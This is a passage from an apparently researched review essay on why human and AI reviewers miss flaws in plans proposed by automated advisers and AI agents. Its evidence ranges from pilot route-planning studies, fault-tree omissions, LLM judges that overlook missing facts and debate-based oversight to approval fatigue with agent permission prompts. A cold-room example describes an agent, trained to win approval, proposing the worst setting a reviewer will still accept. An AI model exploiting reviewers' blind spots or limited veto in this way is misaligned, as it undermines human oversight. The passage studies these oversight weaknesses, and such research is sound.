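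The recordings are limited evidence because people thinking aloud don't voice every thought. A pilot may have silently considered the forecast's uncertainty and dismissed it. All the pilots also did the cases in the same order, so by the third case the automatic group had already seen the program suggest two good routes. They may have been willing to fall back on it partly because those routes had given them reason to trust it. Collins's defence of people who follow a usually reliable adviser would partly apply to them. It applies less well to A9, who had the weather information in front of him and preferred the western route after the experiment.

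### When the computer's route was better

The second case shows what pilots can miss without a suggestion. A line of storms lay across the route of a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The northern and southern detours were about equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. The southern detour looked easier because the storm on that side was smaller.

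Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, a route that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine pilots in the constraints group and all ten in the automatic group went north. This difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.044).

Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map. But lack of exploration can't fully explain why four of the ten went south. Eight had worked out routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of those four had a northern route to compare. There were so many possible paths that a pilot could easily draw an inefficient route on the better side.

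The pilots with computer-made routes weren't all more careful. Seven of the ten in the constraints group never opened the wind map either, yet nine of the group went north. The program had already taken the winds into account when it calculated fuel and time. Skipping the check did no harm in this case because the program handled wind well. In the third case, it was dangerous because the program didn't handle uncertainty at all. A reviewer who looks only at the finished route can't easily tell these situations apart. Knowing what the program leaves out of its calculations would help.

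Working by hand caused other problems. In the third case, two pilots in the sketching group each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another chose a route all the way round the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple principle that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. People who do more of the planning themselves also make mistakes, and they don't always explore more alternatives.

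The fourth case was a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting that way, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. The southern route took three minutes longer and burned 167 kilograms more fuel, about 2%. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten of the 30 pilots took the southern route.

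In this case, one pilot in the constraints group questioned the forecast even after seeing a suggestion. He asked the program for a route twice, with stricter and then looser limits, and it gave him the northern one both times. He then weighed the uncertainty of the forecast against the drawbacks of staying well clear of the storm, and flew south. The storm was isolated and the choice was fairly simple, which may have made the forecast easier to question than in the third case.

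Layton and colleagues don't treat either choice in the fourth case as a mistake. Some pilots cared more about time and fuel, while others would sacrifice a little for extra safety, and the researchers saw no objective way to decide between them. A competent plan can therefore reflect a trade-off that the reviewer wouldn't have made. The researchers conclude that people need the means to build their own alternatives even when the computer suggests a plan.

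The researchers also suggest changes to the tool, such as showing the best route on each side of a storm or warning when a route passes close to a storm that is still developing. They didn't test these ideas, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one the computer overlooked.

### The same experiment with dispatchers

Pilots plan flights with dispatchers, who work for the airline on the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers. It examined when a computer-made flight plan influences a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how it changes the dispatcher's thinking.

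*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) then brought the two professions together, for a total of 57 people. A program is brittle if it tends to fail in situations that its design doesn't cover. The designers may not have foreseen the situation, or they may have simplified the problem on purpose to save time or money, or because the technology allowed nothing better. The flight planner worked well when the forecast was good enough, but it was brittle because it ignored the uncertainty of forecasts.

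The usual safeguard against brittleness is to have a person make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton found that seeing a program's recommendation early in the work on a problem can change how a person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. They conclude that when the program's brittleness produces a poor recommendation, this influence can push the person strongly towards a poor decision. This is a serious problem for the safeguard, because the person is there to catch poor recommendations.

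The pilots' choices don't fully support the emphasis on an early recommendation. The automatic group had a route from the outset and the constraints group had to ask for one, but the two groups made similar choices. In the first case, nine pilots in each group took the program's route. In the third, four in the automatic group and three in the constraints group took the poor route. Having a complete route seems to have mattered more than whether the pilots had to ask for it. However, some pilots in the constraints group asked for a route after only a brief look at the weather, so they also saw it early.

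In a more recent thesis on AI decision support, Zhang similarly argues that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the decision process, and that AI support should fit what the person is trying to do at that moment instead of going straight to a final answer. For example, a dispatcher might first ask for the winds on both sides of a storm, and request a complete route only after deciding which side to take.

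### Design fixation and AI images

Designers have a related problem called design fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of an example when trying to create something new. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues tested whether an AI image generator helps people avoid this fixation. Sixty participants worked on a visual design task. Those who used the generator stuck more closely to the initial example than those who worked without it. They also produced fewer ideas, which were less varied and less original.

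The pilots' program supplied a new option and drew some of them towards it. The designers, however, had seen the example before they used the AI, and the generator seems to have strengthened the example's pull. A plausible reason is that people describe the example in their prompts and get back variations on it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did find that the results depended on how participants wrote their prompts and used the images.

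The experiment used older image generators, and newer ones may produce more varied results from the same prompt. It also measured the range of people's ideas, not whether they chose a bad one, so it can't show that fixation leads reviewers to approve poor plans. But a reviewer who asks an agent to improve a plan they dislike may have the same difficulty. If the request keeps the plan's goal and criteria, the agent will probably return another version of it.

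## What happens when the plan sets the list of options

Even when a plan doesn't bias a reviewer's judgment, it can lead to a poor decision by leaving out an option they would have preferred. The reviewer may weigh every listed option correctly but not notice the omission, or they may notice it but be unable to add the option because they can only accept or reject what the agent proposes.

### Missing branches

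A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use it to judge how likely the failure is and what to check. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when major branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

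The researchers showed the full tree to 93 college students. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch of their tree. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

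Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put about 47% under other problems, but they put only 14% there. They assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the remaining ones, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports similar results for the other shortened tree, and for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

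| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The share the mechanics assigned to other problems was about half of what it should have been, compared with less than a third among students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

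In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. An incomplete list of risks can therefore make a whole project look safer. If an agent plans to move a customer database and lists only three of the four things that could go wrong, the reviewer may underestimate the chance that the move fails.

The way an author divides a list matters too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch of the tree in two made it seem more important, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

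*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three explanations for the missing-branch effect. The first is availability. People judge a cause likely when examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch doesn't bring any to mind. The second is ambiguity about what each branch covers, which might lead someone to count an ignition fault under the battery. The third is credibility, since people may assume whoever drew the tree included all the major causes.

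If credibility explains the effect, the effect is largely reasonable trust, much like following an AI with a good stated record. This explanation fits the students better than the mechanics, who presumably knew that ignition faults are common, since mechanics with the full tree blamed the ignition for about a quarter of failures. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because moving faults from one branch to another wouldn't lower the estimate for all starting failures combined.

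Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If reviewers assume that a list is complete, the agent should tell them what it left out and why. If the missing options don't come to mind, reviewers may need to think of their own options before they read the list.

### How well AI reviewers notice omissions

An AI reviewer may be a poor safeguard against omissions, even though it can compare long documents quickly. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 language models find omissions in a very simple case. They gave each model an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, a measure that falls when a model overlooks missing lines or reports lines that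 aren't missing. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

Added lines were much easier to find than removed ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of a text, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. When they put a placeholder in place of each removed line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although a placeholder would help any reader by showing where to look. The models they tested are also well behind current ones, which may do much better. But someone reviewing a plan has a harder task, because they rarely have a complete version to compare it with.

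Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI systems that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second AI model can judge the note by comparing it with the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact from the consultation, such as an antibiotic allergy. In another 202, one note contained an added or altered fact.

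They tried eight versions of the judge, varying the instructions, answer format and number of attempts. When a note had an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a note was missing a fact, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

In ordinary use, a judge sees only one note, with no second version to compare it with. The most sensitive versions flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not a fact was missing.

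Changing the task worked better. One method had a model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each of them in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another did both steps in a single prompt and flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, still missing nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. Part of the single prompt's advantage may come from its generous reasoning budget, which the eight original judges lacked. Fox and colleagues run a judge of this kind commercially, so they have an interest in how such methods perform.

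People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Reviewers can check facts one by one only if they have a source that contains them. For a clinical note they can use the transcript, but a plan may be based on only a one-line request. From "repair my television by six", a reviewer can check that the plan covers everything requested, but can't learn which repairers exist.

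*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a list of options is hard to check for gaps. A reviewer who could always tell whether an option was acceptable could find every bad option on the list by checking each entry. But even this reviewer would have to think of a missing option in order to find it, which is work the list should have saved them. They couldn't confirm that the list was complete unless they knew how many acceptable options existed or checked every possible candidate.

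Suppose ten repairers would suit the television owner, and an agent lists six of them along with two shops that have closed. A reviewer who removes the closed shops raises the share of good entries from 75% to 100%. The list still includes only six of the ten suitable repairers, and checking the list again won't add the other four.

Chen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on answer keys that listed the words with a given meaning. They added two wrong words to some keys and removed two correct words from others. Two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that was already correct.

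OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took an easier test, in which it saw all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could find a missing word by scanning the candidates. The model caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct keys and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

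Reasoning can help an AI write a complete list, at least when a clear rule defines what belongs on it. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write the word lists itself, turning on its reasoning raised its F1 score from 67 to 98. Reasoning did not improve the tests GPT-5.1 wrote for computer programs, where it had no simple rule for telling a correct program from a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did get better at writing these tests with reasoning, improving from 65 to 86.

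Something similar probably applies to plans. An agent can list "every authorised repairer within five miles" by checking whether each repairer is authorised and close enough, but it has no such test for "every sensible way to deal with a broken television", which might include buying a new one.

Chen and colleagues also found a simple way to screen AI-written sets of tests. They discarded any set that rejected a program they already knew to be correct. Before this screening, the sets wrongly rejected 58 to 92% of correct programs, depending on the model that wrote them. The sets that passed wrongly rejected 5% or less, but only 5 to 39% of sets passed. A reviewer could likewise check whether the agent's list includes an option they already know to be good. If it leaves out a repairer they would happily use, the agent's criteria may be too narrow.

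### A reviewer who can only accept or reject

Noticing a missing option doesn't help a reviewer who has no power to add it. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of this situation, which economists call the agenda-setter model. In their model, officials propose a level of public spending, and voters either approve it or fall back on another level, such as last year's. The voters know what they want and make no mistakes, so a bad result comes entirely from the officials' control over the proposal.

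To illustrate the model, suppose a warehouse's cold room is at 10°C and an agent proposes changes to the setting. The manager who reviews its proposals prefers 4°C and considers a degree too cold just as bad as a degree too warm. The agent aims to make the stock last as long as possible, so it would choose −5°C. The manager can only accept or reject the proposal, and a rejection leaves the room at 10°C.

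The current setting is 6 degrees from the manager's ideal, so the manager will accept anything from −2 to 10, assuming they accept a proposal that is exactly as good as the current setting. If the agent can predict this, it will propose −2, the acceptable setting closest to −5. The manager approves a change of 12 degrees and gains nothing, because −2 is as far from 4 as 10 was. This involves no anchoring or automation bias, since the manager judged the proposal correctly and rejecting it would have been no better.

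In general, if the status quo is q and the reviewer's ideal is a lower number r, the reviewer accepts anything from 2r − q to q. A worse status quo widens this range and gives the proposer more freedom. If the room were at 6°C, the manager would accept only 2 to 6, and the agent would propose 2. If it were at 14°C, the manager would accept −6 to 14, and the agent could get its preferred −5. A reviewer with an urgent problem, such as a website that is down, is therefore in a weak position.

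Accepting or rejecting works well when the agent wants nearly the same thing as the reviewer. An agent that preferred 3°C would propose it, leaving the manager only 1 degree from their ideal. The model also assumes that the agent can predict what the manager will accept. If the agent ignored the manager's wishes and proposed −5°C, the manager would reject it. Developers would not have to program the strategy deliberately, though. If they rewarded an agent both for long-lasting stock and for winning approval, training could push its proposals towards −2°C.

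A manager with the power to edit the plan could replace −2 with 4, which would change the result. But editing helps only if the reviewer knows of the better option. The settings on a thermostat are obvious, but a television owner who has never heard of the cheapest repairer can't add that repairer to the plan. Sending the plan back can also help, because the reviewer can wait for a better proposal instead of settling for the status quo. However, each round takes time, and the next proposal may be no better.

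### Offering several options

A list of plans gives the reviewer more choice only if the plans differ in ways the reviewer cares about. If an agent offered the manager settings of −6, −4 and −2, the manager would pick −2 and be no better off than with a single proposal.

Showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm could prevent this. Smith and colleagues, the flight-planning researchers who proposed the idea, speculated that comparing the routes might prompt pilots to ask which would be better if the forecast was wrong.

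If the agent in the cold-room example had to offer its best setting below freezing and its best at 0°C or above, it would offer −5°C and 0°C, because it prefers settings closer to −5°C. The manager would choose 0°C, which is 4 degrees from their ideal, over keeping the room at 10°C, which is 6 degrees away. But the benefit depends on where the boundary is. If it were at −3°C, the agent would offer −5°C and −3°C, and the manager would reject both and keep the room at 10°C.

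The criteria for generating options also matter. On the flight to San Antonio, a program that looked for the best route on each side under the same default limits might have found no western route. Smith and colleagues warned that pilots might also fixate on the routes shown, so reviewers still need a way to add their own options.

The rest of the list may also affect which option people choose. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters and asked which they liked most. Despite the title, the researchers made the posters by hand to control how much the designs varied. In the varied grids, the posters ranged from very plain to very busy, with two in the middle. People chose one of those two 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

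Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average poster, which shifts their choice towards the middle. But the middle posters may have been the best, since many people like designs that are neither bare nor cluttered. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by putting the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another.

The researchers also report that the pull was weaker when the eight posters looked alike, with people choosing the two middle posters only 34% of the time. This comparison is unreliable because the similar grids had four central posters and the researchers counted only two of them. If people chose the other two equally often, about 68% of their choices went to central posters, which is more than in the varied grids.

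Chen and Jiao note that the results also fit the compromise effect, a preference for intermediate options that researchers have found in other choices. If reviewers of plans have the same preference, an agent can influence them by changing the extremes it includes. Among repairs at $100, $200 and $300, the middle option costs $200. If the agent drops the cheapest and adds one at $500, the middle option costs $300. Posters have no correct answer, however, so the experiment can't show whether a preference for the middle makes people's decisions worse.

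### One adviser or two opposed advisers

A second adviser could propose options that the first left out. In the cold-room example, suppose another agent wants to save electricity and would choose 13°C. Each agent can respond to the other's proposals, and the manager takes whichever is closest to 4. The first agent proposes −2, which is 6 degrees away. The second can beat it with 9, which is 5 degrees away. The first can then offer 0, the second 7, and so on. Each agent would rather move closer to 4 than let the other win, so the proposals end at 4, and the manager gets their ideal setting without any power to edit.

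A second agent with much the same aim changes nothing. If its own choice is −3, it would also propose −2, the acceptable setting it likes best. An agent whose own choice was 0 would help somewhat, even though 0 is also colder than the manager's ideal. It would propose 0, leaving the manager 4 degrees from their ideal instead of 6. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that both agents know what the manager wants and can find every possible setting.

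AI safety researchers have tested opposed advisers in a format called debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In the 2024 paper *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They used weaker language models as the judges. When the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, judges were more accurate with debate on every type of task. Debate also beat having no adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

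Random assignment puts consultancy at a disadvantage because the consultant, a single adviser, has to argue for a wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary agent would usually argue for the answer it rated best. But even when Kenton and colleagues let the models choose their answers, the models persuaded the judge of wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancy.

The researchers always gave the judges a list of answers that included the correct one. An opponent can evidently help a reviewer choose from such a list, but the experiment didn't test whether an opponent would help when the right option is missing. For example, two debaters arguing over which of two authorised repairers is nearer may never mention the cheaper shop down the road.

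More recent work suggests that a second AI model won't reliably find what the first one missed. When Fox and colleagues asked their best judge about each clinical note eight times instead of once, its score on missing facts rose only from 58.5% to 63.4%, where 50% is chance. When they repeated two of their designs with a model from a different company, it scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts, but only 55% and 68% on missing ones. Chen and colleagues found that pooling 16 lists from the same model still covered only about 80% of the correct entries. None of these experiments tested two models against each other, but they suggest that AI models can miss the same kinds of things.

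The cold-room example suggests giving the second agent a different goal, such as finding the cheapest repair, instead of asking it to criticise the first agent's plan. That goal gives it a reason to look beyond the authorised shops, whereas it could review a plan to use the nearest authorised shop without considering any shop that isn't authorised.

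## Why reviewers check a plausible plan less

A missing option is hard to notice, but reviewers also overlook mistakes they could find with a glance at the evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often this happens in a simulated-flight experiment published in 1999.

In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

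The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map showed were wrong. Students followed 65% of these on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

This is hard to explain as reasonable trust. The gauges were always right, so once a student had read one, the aid's advice added nothing. Nor did the students think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed it was right about 82% of the time, while the true figure was about 94%. Skipping the gauges could have been reasonable if it had freed them to concentrate on the joystick, but they followed the target no better than the other group and found the work just as hard.

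Even so, the aid improved their overall results. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

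Professionals make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, but they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so.

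In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found no detectable benefit from adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 of the six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the teaching didn't reduce the number of events they missed, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check.

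### When disagreeing takes more work

Approving a plan usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean explaining what is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. They could accept the value or flag it as wrong. Half of them also had to type the correct value whenever they flagged one.

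People who had to type corrections flagged fewer of the AI's values, both wrong and right. They may have flagged fewer right ones because looking for a replacement showed them that the AI's value was correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work made people more willing to accept values but no less accurate overall. Accepting more values is still a problem when missing an error does more harm than making a needless correction.

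The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules about which emissions to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, someone reviewing a plan can spot a wrong date by comparing it with the request, but has to think harder to question a rule such as "use only authorised repairers".

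Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite flagging more correct values as wrong. But four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours sceptics. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, their false alarms would matter much more.

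Two other changes had no clear effect: offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and making the AI's first three values all right or all wrong. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's values, so the results can't show how many errors people would have avoided by reading the tables without them.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a plan is any good, and the sensible response is to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI advice changes how readily people admit they don't know. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a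 language model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for some participants and not for others. Half of each group gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| | No AI advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payment | 35% | 1% |
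| Declined to answer, payment | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, no payment | 27% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, payment | 27% | 14% |

Payment doubled the accuracy of people who saw the advice and made them slightly more willing to decline, but they still did much worse than people who didn't see it. These figures work out to a loss of about 6.5 cents per question for participants with money at stake who had AI advice, and less than 1 cent for those who didn't.

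Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible. But Collins's defence of people who follow a supposedly reliable adviser applies here too, because some newer models could answer most of the questions and participants might well have expected the AI to be right. In an earlier experiment without payment, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 30. Their confidence was misplaced, but someone who is 76% sure should answer even with money at stake, because the bet makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

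Trust doesn't fully explain the effect of payment, though. People followed the advice less when they were paid, even though its quality was the same. In the experiment where they had to request advice and were reminded of the stakes each time, they requested it for 4.5 of the six questions on average with money at stake and 5.3 without. Some people had evidently been accepting answers that they could have improved on with a little effort. Those with money at stake may have improved on them by searching online, but the researchers didn't record whether they did.

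The bonus in the emissions experiment may have failed because it went only to the top tenth, whereas here every answer gained or lost money. Few reviewers of an agent's plans face such an immediate penalty. Many can also only approve or reject a plan, with no way to record that they couldn't tell.

### Judging whole plans

Reviewers can check an instruction against a gauge, but they often have nothing similar to check a plan against. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants could edit the assistant's plans before it acted, step in as it carried them out, do both, or do neither, depending on their group. The researchers scored each of the six plans from 1 to 5, and three scored below 5.

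The table shows how many people in the group with neither option trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and how often the plan did. The last column gives the average scores in the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Plan's score | Trusted the plan | Correct result | Score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 and 2.9 |
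| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.7 and 4.6 |

On average, 86% of this group trusted each flawed plan and 87% trusted each good one. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated when someone trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. By this measure, the four groups were right 50 or 51% of the time. A person who trusted every plan as written would have been right 50% of the time. Letting people edit the plans didn't make them better at telling which ones to trust.

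The measure is somewhat unfair to the participants, because it compares their trust with the plan's score instead of its result. The credit card plan had a mediocre score but worked 78% of the time, so the 79% who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The Japan plan had a perfect score but usually failed because the assistant picked the wrong itinerary later, which nobody could have seen in the plan. The currency plan is much clearer evidence of too little checking, since it was certain to fail under a rule the tutorial had explained.

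Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one to try to improve it. Editing made the alarm plan significantly worse, and the share of correct results was 75% and 82% in the groups that could edit, compared with 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't. The television plan's score also fell, even though it had room to improve, unlike a plan that already has the top score of 5. The participants were also learning an unfamiliar format, in which a misplaced step could cause the assistant to skip an action.

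Across all six tasks, the assistant got the right result 54% of the time when users did nothing, 47% when they could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only step in later, and 56% when they could do both. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. People who could edit were less confident in the plans and found the work more demanding, and their effort didn't clearly improve the results.

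Part of the reason may be that people judge a plan by whether it looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked answers that a web-browsing agent had found. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

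Several people who accepted wrong answers explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This reviewer checked the evidence, but an agent can still fail on a criterion the reviewer didn't think of. In an earlier test, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

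The 12 people answered different questions with each display, so the checklist may have come with easier questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an improved display around the checklist and tested it with another small group. People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

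An explanation can help if it comes from someone who has checked the plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the plans, and half of them were wrong. People judged 76% of the plans correctly without an explanation and 88% with one. But the researchers wrote the explanations, which stated whether the plan was correct and what had gone wrong. An agent's reasons for its own plan are much less reliable, and these results don't show whether reviewers do better without them.

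The same experiment let people ask GPT-4o to rewrite part of a plan. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, which was not a significant change. If anything, they trusted the planner slightly more, though it was no more reliable than before. Having a say in a plan may make people feel that someone has checked it.

### What approval rates can show

Outside experiments, users' approval rate is the easiest thing to measure. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take an action, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

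A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are missing harmful requests, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer approves 97%. The 30 rejections might include all 10 harmful requests, in which case the false acceptance rate (the share of harmful requests approved) is zero, or none of them, in which case it is 100%.

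Approval rates also leave out the actions that users have stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But some users supervise the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

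Watching people work doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers and classified 56% of their actions involving AI tools as biased. That figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they had to infer bias from what the developers did and said. Accepting a suggestion without reading it closely might be a bias, or it might be a sensible way to save time if a test will catch any mistake a minute later.

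Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in such a setting, and the decline fits approval fatigue. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic uses the result to promote its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

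The false acceptance rate also depends on what counts as a bad proposal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually approved about 40% of those seven.

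Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could always allow it, never allow it or have the agent ask each time. They let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules weren't too permissive. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when the agent asked.

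Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. A person who asks an agent to book a flight may be glad when it offers to add the trip to their calendar, even though they didn't request that step.

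## How AI reviewers judge a proposal they have been shown

An AI reviewer, or judge, can approve an answer that it could have proved wrong. A judge that reads a solution without solving the problem itself may check only whether the answer looks right, not whether it is.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested an AI judge on school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that got 93% of the problems right on its own. Zhou showed it wrong answers with their reasoning, and told it to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject anything it was unsure of. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

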